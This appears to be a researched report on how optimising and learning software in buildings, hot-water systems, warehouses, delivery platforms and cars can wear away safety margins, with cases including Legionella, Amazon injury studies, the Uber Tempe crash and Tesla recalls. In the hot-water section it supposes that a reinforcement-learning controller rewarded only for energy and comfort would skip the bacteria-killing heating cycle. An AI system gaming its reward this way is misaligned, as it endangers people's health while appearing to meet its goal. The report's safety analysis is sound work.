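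The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Facility managers could easily recognise when a constraint was broken, but they found it very difficult to list every constraint in advance because nobody had asked them to before. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted, and at times the AI had no permitted action. At other times, the conventional program took sensible actions that the AI's constraints ruled out. In both cases, the team worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

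These were all cases of too much constraint, which is easier to notice than too little. When a limit is too tight, the software runs out of options or performs worse than the old program, and someone investigates, whereas a missing limit lets the software keep running while the energy figures improve. A long list of constraints is therefore good evidence that the engineers were careful, but weaker evidence that the list is complete.

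More recent projects put simpler limits on the learning software. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), fixed code stopped a home's heating controller from setting a target temperature below 17 °C. Ali and colleagues let a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per step, whatever the learned policy outputs. Their controller has so far run on 104 hotel units only in "shadow" mode, recording advice without acting on it, so they have no measured savings or comfort results from live control.

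*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes to replace any unsafe command in a data centre with the nearest permitted one, and to test policies on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the real site. The nearest permitted command to a forbidden one is always at the edge of the permitted range, so this safeguard would prevent a violation but leave the command exactly at its limit. The engineers who set that limit therefore need to have built a margin into it. The simulation can reveal only the dangers its builders modelled.

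Results on whether learned controllers stay within their limits are mixed. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learned controller at an Australian university delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, against 8.03 for the rule-based one. It also ran the chillers below their minimum load more often, though only briefly and when little cooling was needed. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of safety guarantees as an obstacle to adoption. One reason it gives is that a neural network will produce an answer even for a physically impossible situation, whereas a conventional solver could report that it had found no solution.

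### Hot water and Legionella

Hot water systems can carry a danger that an energy optimiser's usual sensors don't detect. Legionella bacteria live in plumbing and can cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch mostly by breathing in contaminated droplets. Heat controls the bacteria, but heating water is expensive. According to Hammes, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Foresight 2035*, conventional water heating can account for 17–39% of a building's energy costs.

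A common rule is to store hot water above 60 °C. Legionella grows best below 42 °C, and laboratory studies have not conclusively shown growth above 50 °C. But real buildings have cool corners and unused pipes, and an analysis of more than 290,000 samples found that problems begin when the water falls below about 53 °C. Hammes and colleagues also describe a clinic that lowered its water from 60 to 57 °C, a change few people at the taps would have noticed. Legionella became more common, except where the clinic also disinfected the water with chlorine dioxide.

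Rhoads, Ji and colleagues (2015), in *Water heater temperature set point and water use patterns influence Legionella pneumophila*, ran heaters at five settings from 39 to 58 °C and confirmed that the setting was critical in suppressing the growth of *Legionella*. But hotter water can scald. According to *Flushing as a Control Measure for Legionella spp*, American households commonly set their heaters to 49 °C, following government advice meant to prevent scalding and save energy. A designer who adds a minimum temperature to control bacteria may therefore also need mixing valves to prevent burns.

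An energy-saving project at a 400-bed hospital in Sherbrooke, Canada, shows how the danger can arise without any AI. The hospital installed heat exchangers that used waste heat to warm water before it reached the heaters. The water in the exchangers was between 9 and 46 °C and stood still about half the time. Within a year, two patients had caught Legionnaires' disease. Bédard, Lévesque and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Conservation and the Promotion of Legionella pneumophila Growth*, found Legionella bacteria in 22 of 25 taps in the wing where the patients had mainly stayed. They later sampled that wing's exchanger and measured 510 bacterial colonies per litre in the incoming water and 88,000 in the outgoing water.

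Bédard and colleagues concluded that the exchanger had promoted Legionella growth and may have contributed to the infections. They could not be certain, because investigators had found the same strain in the hospital's water in 1995, the hot water was already below 55 °C before the outbreak, and the exchanger in another wing contained no Legionella. The two exchangers saved an estimated $700 to $1,700 a month in energy, while one hospital stay for the disease costs about $34,000. One such stay would therefore cancel between 20 months and four years of savings, before counting the harm to the patient.

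Learning software can now control the same temperatures. In *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018) tested a reinforcement-learning controller for hot-water tanks in a group of 32 Dutch houses. Houses with the new controller used about 20% less energy for hot water than those under conventional control. The reward covered energy, comfort and learning about the system, but not bacteria. The water leaving the tank stayed comfortably warm, but the controller at times let the water in the middle cool almost to 40 °C, close to the range where Legionella grows best.

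Every two weeks the tanks still heated up to 65 °C to kill Legionella. Kazmi and colleagues noted that the controller could also have managed this cycle, but they thought it prudent to leave a health measure alone. The protection thus depended on engineers who knew what the cycle was for. A controller with only that reward would have scored better by skipping the cycle, because it used energy to make the water hotter than anyone needed for a shower.

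*Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) does account for the bacteria. The team tested a controller in an occupied house in Indiana. It uses machine learning to forecast when people will want hot water, then calculates the cheapest way to heat it. It adds a penalty whenever the planned average temperature of the tank falls below 48.8 °C, but it weighs that penalty against electricity and comfort, so the plan can still go below that temperature. After some trial and error, the team switched the penalty off during and just after medium or large uses of hot water, because it was making the controller overheat the tank during long showers. The system cut energy costs by 23–28% on average, compared with a standard heater on a higher-voltage circuit.

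The change may have been harmless, since the risk of Legionella growth depends on the long-term average temperature and a shower is short. But the engineers knew about the danger, wrote a constraint for it into the formula, and then relaxed that constraint when it interfered with performance. Rasmussen's pressure towards efficiency can act on the constraints themselves as well as on the people who work within them. *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments* recommends a risk analysis before anyone lowers heater settings or shuts heaters off to save energy. It cites a survey that found Legionella in the sediment of 45% of heaters set below 40 °C, compared with 14% of those set higher.

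Test results arrive too slowly to correct a mistake of this kind. The controller in Indiana chooses a new setting every five minutes, while the laboratory culture used at Sherbrooke takes up to ten days. An optimiser choosing settings every five minutes could make up to 2,880 decisions before one test result came back. Engineers therefore rely on temperature instead of measuring the bacteria directly, and the safety of the system depends on how well they choose that temperature.

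Legionella can be controlled without a fixed minimum water temperature. Hammes and colleagues describe a new British hospital that has run its hot water at only 42–43 °C, treating it with copper and silver. Staff took 1,600 samples over six years and found no Legionella by culture, and the estimated energy saving was 33%. An older hospital with 870 beds had much worse results when it lowered its hot water to 50 °C, even with similar treatment. The new building had used disinfection from the start, along with extensive flushing at every tap. An optimiser connected only to the heater could set the same low temperature, but could not carry out the disinfection, flushing and sampling that accompanied it.

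## Warehouses and delivery platforms: speed targets and injuries

Warehouse workers' muscles and tendons need time to recover between lifts, and delivery riders need a few seconds to look before turning. Software that shortens these intervals can contribute to injuries even when no machine fails. Most of the evidence concerns robots, conventional tracking software and company rules, and it rarely shows whether machine learning set the pace.

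### How software sets the pace

Task allocation software chooses who does which job next. On a delivery platform, it matches orders with riders and may combine several orders into one trip. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers, who take items out ("picking") or put them in ("stowing"). This saves workers a lot of walking, but walking also gave their arms and backs a rest.

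Companies can add a pace target to each job. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), describes Amazon's targets. Workers told the investigators that they had to pick up to 450 items an hour, or stow up to 350. One had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and toilet visits and machine faults counted against him. In some jobs Amazon also ranks workers and sends automatic warnings to the slowest 5%, so there are always workers in that group, however fast everyone works. In October 2020 only people working at less than half the expected rate received these warnings, but the investigators did not know whether that limit still applied.

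A delivery-time estimate adds up the time for cooking the food, reaching the restaurant, riding to the customer and handing over the order. A platform can learn each part from past deliveries. If some riders saved time by running red lights, those trips still appear in the data as ordinary fast deliveries. The estimate becomes a pace target if the platform penalises riders who miss it.

Such a system can tighten its own targets. Suppose riders aim to finish 5% early, so that one slow lift does not make them late, and the platform sets each new limit to the typical time under the last one. If $L_n$ is the limit in round $n$, then

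$$L_{n+1}=0.95\,L_n$$

A 40-minute limit falls to 38 minutes after one update and to 31 after five, although the roads are no faster. If the platform learned only from the fastest deliveries, the limit would fall more quickly. It stops falling when riders can no longer beat it, and by then they may have no spare time. A designer could stop the decline earlier by setting a minimum time based on distance and legal speeds.

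Turnover can also raise a target. Suppose a team's picking rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 items an hour and a standard deviation of 40. If the slowest 5% leave, the mean rises to about 304 without anyone working faster, and a target tied to the mean goes up for everyone who stays.

In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says it bases expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and asks only for what the vast majority already do. Such a target is easier to meet than one based on the fastest workers. But a pace that most workers can sustain for a week may still be unsafe, because strain injuries can take months to develop.

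Allocation software can also protect people. Amazon uses algorithms that direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height. The company says they reduce cumulative forces by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder.

### Robots and two kinds of injury

The best measured evidence comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), a peer-reviewed comparison of robotic and traditional warehouses. It covers more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that caused a worker to miss work. They had 77% more non-severe injuries, such as strains, which often led to lighter duties.

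George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), a summary of the study, links the fall in severe injuries to machines taking over heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites often found the job less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as fast as those at traditional sites. Because these workers chose to post, their accounts help explain the injury figures but can't confirm them.

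The study's statistical methods include a triple-difference model, which measures how a gap between two groups changes, then compares that change across a third division, such as busy and quiet periods. This controls for many fixed differences between sites, such as an older building or heavier products, but not for a difference that appears only at robotic sites during busy periods, such as a larger intake of inexperienced temporary staff. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries "at least partially" to the faster pace.

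Whether total injuries rise depends on the mix of injuries before a warehouse adds robots. The table applies the two percentages to 100 injuries at hypothetical traditional warehouses.

| Severe and non-severe injuries before | Severe with robots | Non-severe with robots | Total with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 30 | 89 | 119 |
| 66 and 34 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 and 20 | 48 | 35 | 83 |

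The figures in the middle row could look the same even if robots had no effect on injuries, if robotic sites gave light duties to more injured workers instead of sending them home. Such reclassification could account for part of the change, but it would not easily explain the link with pace. Light duty is common at Amazon. According to The Nation (2024), the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 Amazon employees, against 1.6 at other warehouses.

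Simpler comparisons of Amazon's sites contradict each other. OnLabor cites an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, in which robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than other Amazon sites. Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower rates in 2022, both for injuries that caused missed work and for all injuries it had to record. Part of the conflict comes from definitions, because the coalition counts light-duty cases as serious, while Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe.

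### Amazon's internal studies

Injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the company started Project Soteria to find out why. Its researchers analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and considered 42 variables, including workload, discipline and staffing. According to the Senate report, they found that faster work was associated with more injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Every 15 additional hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

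Amazon had paused its automatic warnings in March 2020, and the Soteria team recommended keeping the pause and giving workers more time off. Senior managers rejected both ideas and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity. When the warnings resumed that October, Amazon sent them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but later went back to 5%.

The team then looked for the highest picking rate that kept the likelihood of injury below a threshold, a standard optimisation problem. It calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 with no more injuries if Amazon also made other changes. These included increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%, filling every position, and issuing many more warnings, even though the team had linked warnings to injuries. The plan would have used the benefit of the extra rest to raise output, much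 as a plant operator uses steadier control to run closer to a limit. The investigators found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

Soteria's evidence has a weakness. Within a few weeks in March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring pace, allowed unlimited unpaid time off and paused the warnings, while the pandemic caused other disruption, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. In 2022 a second Amazon team called Core AI, made up of economists, engineers and scientists, analysed later data from the project and reached the opposite conclusion. People who averaged 250 items an hour had close to half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury.

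This finding has a similar problem, because slow work can result from an injury. A picker with a sore shoulder may slow down before reporting it. One worker told the investigators that an injury had cut his rate from 212 picks an hour to 55. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the targets they faced. Neither team assigned people to different speeds at random, so it remains unclear whether work speed affects injuries.

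A trial at a warehouse in Washington state suggests that injuries can be reduced without lowering output. From April to June 2021, pickers there spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their musculoskeletal injuries, such as strains and sprains, fell by 50%. Their picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first but finished above its starting level. Three months at one site may have produced too few injuries for a reliable estimate of the reduction.

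Around 2021 another study, Project Elderwand, examined picking and back injuries. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, when workers were averaging 2,398, and estimated that this would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. But 1,940 is 19.1% less than 2,398, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. Elderwand also found that each additional 100 picks raised injury risk by 0.7–0.9%, so the limit could reduce risk by only about 3–4%.

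Amazon tested software meant to impose breaks on fast workers and calls the intervention ineffective. An Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit for technical reasons, and the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether a slower pace would reduce injuries.

Amazon also calls Soteria's analysis unsound. It cites a Washington judge who heard six weeks of testimony and cancelled the state's safety citations against the company. The judge ruled that the state regulator had not shown that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The Senate investigators also had limited evidence. They interviewed 135 workers, who were not a random sample of a workforce of more than 800,000, and received only 285 documents from Amazon. According to GeekWire, the company also stressed that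 the report came from Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's chair, and not from the whole committee.

### Amazon's injury rates since 2019

Amazon's main argument is that injuries fell while its deliveries became faster. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that caused missed work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. That is a fair objection to equating delivery speed with work pace. But a company-wide trend can't isolate the effect of pace, because Amazon also changed its equipment, training and jobs. Putting more injured workers on light duty could also explain part of the steeper fall in missed-work injuries.

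Amazon reports that its global recordable incident rate fell by another 14% in 2025 and was 43% lower than six years earlier. It also reports that strains and sprains still made up about 57% of its recordable injuries in 2024, although their rate had fallen by 32% in five years.

Amazon's warehouses may be getting safer, but the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts their serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. The Center is a coalition that campaigns against Amazon's practices, but its figures come from injury data that Amazon submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator.

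Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with that of warehouses with more than 1,000 workers. In 2023 these averaged 5.4 recordable injuries per 100 workers, compared with 6.54 at Amazon and 4.8 across the industry. But the Senate investigators calculated that Amazon ran 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so it was comparing itself largely with its own sites.

Injuries at Amazon warehouses rose by as much as 59% at peak times in 2023, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury*. A faster pace is one possible reason, but longer hours and newly hired workers could also raise injuries, and a larger workforce has more injuries even if each person's risk stays the same.

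### Delivery riders

The evidence on delivery riders relies more on testimony. The best-known account is "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", published by the Chinese magazine Renwu in September 2020. Riders for the platforms Meituan and Ele.me described speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. The time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the same feedback as in the 40-minute example, in which riders hurry to meet the limit and their faster times are then used to set a shorter one.

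Renwu also cited police figures from Shanghai, where traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days, on average, in the first half of 2017. This count can't show what caused the accidents. A city with twice as many riders would probably have more accidents even if every platform gave them plenty of time. A useful rate would divide injuries by distance ridden and adjust for weather, traffic and type of bike.

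In 2018 Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London surveyed about 200 drivers and riders in Britain's gig economy. Almost half agreed that time pressure could make them exceed the speed limit, and 42% had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle. People who have had a crash may be more willing to take part, and the answers don't show whether respondents hurried because of a platform's time limit or for other reasons.

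Pay is probably the most important of these reasons. A rider paid £4 per delivery would earn £12 an hour if each one took 20 minutes. Cutting the time to 17 minutes would raise that to about £14, so the rider has a reason to hurry even if the platform sets no time limit. A convincing study would lengthen the limit in some cities, leave pay unchanged, and compare injuries per kilometre with those in cities that kept the old limit. Platforms already record the routes and times needed for much of this work, but they would also need reliable injury reports, including from riders who fear losing work if they report a crash.

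Time limits could be dangerous long before platforms used algorithms. In 1993 Domino's Pizza dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee in the United States after a jury awarded almost $80 million to a woman one of its drivers had hit.

### Rules that limit the pace

Some governments regulate how pace targets affect workers, regardless of the software's purpose. California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. New York passed a similar law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in 2022. The state's Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024 requires employers to identify tasks that could cause strain injuries and reduce the risk.

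In 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers proper notice of their quotas. The fine was large compared with federal workplace safety penalties. OSHA's maximum penalty for a serious violation was just over $16,000, and it proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years. Amazon maintains that it has no fixed quotas. The Senate investigators agree that its targets vary by site, job and season, but argue that workers still face discipline for missing them. A quota law therefore has to cover changing targets and rankings as well as fixed numbers.

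New York's laws have produced an investigation but no clear result. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). The state opened an investigation at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island in early November. Workers there say Amazon has sidestepped one law and ignored the other (Open Society Foundations, *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*). The foundations support the union's campaign, so this is one side's account. Measuring the laws' effect would require comparing injury rates before and after they took effect with rates in states without such laws.

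There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Markey's office (2024) describes a bill that would ban dangerous speed quotas nationwide and make companies disclose their quotas to workers.

China has regulated delivery algorithms more directly. In July 2021 seven government departments, led by the market regulator, told food delivery platforms to assess riders using middle values for order numbers, on-time rates and time online instead of the "strictest algorithm", and to allow more time for deliveries where appropriate. That September Meituan announced that it calculates four time estimates for each order and gives the rider the longest.

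Setting the limit at a middle value may not be enough, since the limit in the 40-minute example already followed the typical delivery and still fell to 31 minutes. Using the longest of several estimates works better if at least one does not depend on riders' recent speeds. It is unclear whether China's instruction has reduced accidents, since a longer limit may do little for riders who still need to hurry to earn enough.

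The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses accidents more directly than the EU AI Act, which puts software that allocates work or monitors workers in a separate employment category. The directive requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems pose to workers, including accidents, strain injuries and stress, and to take preventive measures. It also bans platforms from using these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. These duties apply whether a platform bought its dispatch software to save time or to prevent crashes. However, they protect only people in an employment relationship, not genuinely self-employed couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early for accident figures to show any effect.

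## Vehicles: comfort and convenience features that people rely on for safety

Carmakers sell lane centring and adaptive cruise control mainly to make long drives less tiring. Lane centring steers the car within its lane, and adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. The features can miss obstacles, so carmakers tell drivers to stay alert, but drivers may stop watching the road when the car steers itself.

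Comfort and convenience features can become important to safety in two ways without being designed for it. Drivers may trust a feature to do something it can't do dependably, such as noticing a stopped lorry, and look away from the road. A feature may also replace an existing safeguard, such as a second sensor or an automatic brake. Modern driving software usually combines machine learning, which recognises objects, with hand-written rules, and either part can create the hazard.

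### How a useful feature can cause more crashes

Suppose an attentive driver fails to respond in time to one hazard in 1,000. A new feature handles 99% of hazards and leaves the rest to the driver. As with a plant's protection layers, the chance that a hazard leads to a crash is the chance that the feature misses it multiplied by the chance that the driver then misses it too.

| Situation | Feature misses | Driver misses | Hazards that end in a crash |
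|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | – | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Good feature, attentive driver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Good feature, distracted driver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |
| Excellent feature, driver asleep | 1 in 10,000 | all | 1 in 10,000 |

The good feature makes driving a hundred times safer if the driver keeps watching, but twice as dangerous if the driver misses a fifth of the hazards that the feature doesn't catch. If the driver misses a tenth of them, the feature makes driving neither safer nor more dangerous. An excellent feature improves safety even with nobody watching, so the risk is greatest when a feature works well enough for people to trust it but not well enough to drive alone. These numbers are invented, and they rest on the assumption that the hazards a feature misses are no harder for a person to spot than the others. Some are easier, such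 as a lorry crossing the road in daylight.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. Uber's system was more than a performance system because it was also meant to avoid collisions. But the crash involved both reliance and displacement, and investigators had detailed data on each.

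The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. The timeline below comes from the agency's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
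| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
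| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph | |

The system detected the woman 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

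Uber had added the delay because of false alarms. Whenever the system calculated that only hard braking or a sudden change in braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. The safety argument for the delay was that a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not say that false alarms caused them.

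Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. Under a second rule, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was to sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so without the delay the operator would simply have heard the alert a second earlier.

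The car's recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the two rules' combined effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest Uber allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

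The loss of Volvo's automatic braking probably mattered more. The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

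Volvo ran that simulation on its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was supposed to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

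Uber and Volvo switched the factory system off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The earlier arrangement had replaced a working safeguard with a system that was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a video for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB listed as a further factor that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood that may have impaired her judgement.

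Uber's management had made the operator's inattention more likely and more dangerous. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The NTSB therefore found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight contributed to the crash, as did its failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor an automatic system too little.

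Research cited by the NTSB suggests that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The safety plan depended on her full attention, which people are very poor at sustaining in these conditions. The automation therefore partly explains her inattention, but only partly, because most drivers who monitor such systems do not watch videos at work.

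### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and published its findings in April 2024.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 377 of them, investigators found that another vehicle was at fault, found that Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on, or could not reach a conclusion. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

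The best evidence of reliance comes from 109 frontal crashes with enough data to show when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks of their attention, so passing the checks did not show that a driver was watching the road.

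Some drivers also seem to have relied on automatic steering when it was off. In 55 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch it off without realising, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these cases, the crash followed within five seconds.

NHTSA found that, compared with other makers' Level 2 systems, Autopilot could operate in many conditions but monitored the driver's attention only weakly. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot's steering resisted and then switched off, while the other systems the agency tested paused and then resumed. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much, whereas other makers used words such as "assist".

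NHTSA's figures are good evidence that many drivers stopped supervising Autopilot and that Tesla's safeguards did not prevent this. They don't show that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Drivers without Autopilot also look at their phones, and because investigators looked at crashes, they could not count the times Autopilot braked for a driver who wasn't looking.

Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot in December 2023. It accepted in its recall notice that the controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse in certain circumstances. The fix was a software update that added more checks on drivers using automatic steering outside motorways or near traffic controls. According to Teslarati, the update could also suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the update, according to Tesla's *Recall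 Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Tesla's Autopilot recall reached 99% of cars but may not have solved the problem. NHTSA soon learned of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update (PropertyCasualty360, *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024). When NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. It opened a separate inquiry into the fix in April 2024, and that inquiry still appears to be open.

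### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more capable package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also handle junctions and city streets. Tesla classes it as Level 2 too, and now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Two NHTSA investigations concern situations where drivers may get too little warning to supervise it.

One investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and added software that was meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. This looks like a case of displacement, but the investigators did not test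 whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla estimates that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond.

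The other investigation began in October 2025, after reports that cars using FSD had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In some cases the car stopped at a red light and then drove through it. A driver who has just seen the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, and may have only a moment to brake. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the manoeuvres happen too suddenly for anyone to supervise. The investigation opened as a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed it since.

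*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal cases in federal filings that November, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

Early crash reports can also be misleading. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car had apparently been using driver assistance. The NTSB later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Autopilot may therefore not have caused a crash that happened while it was engaged, and may not even have been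 controlling the car's speed.

### A defect in software that worked as designed

In October 2020 Tesla gave some early users of FSD a function that let the car roll through certain stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to have switched the function on, and every road into the junction had to have a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph in good visibility, and the system had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

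These were hand-written rules, and no component had to fail for the car to roll through a stop sign. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. It recalled 53,822 cars and estimated that all of them had the defect, but knew of no related crashes, injuries or deaths. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the function a defect related to vehicle safety.

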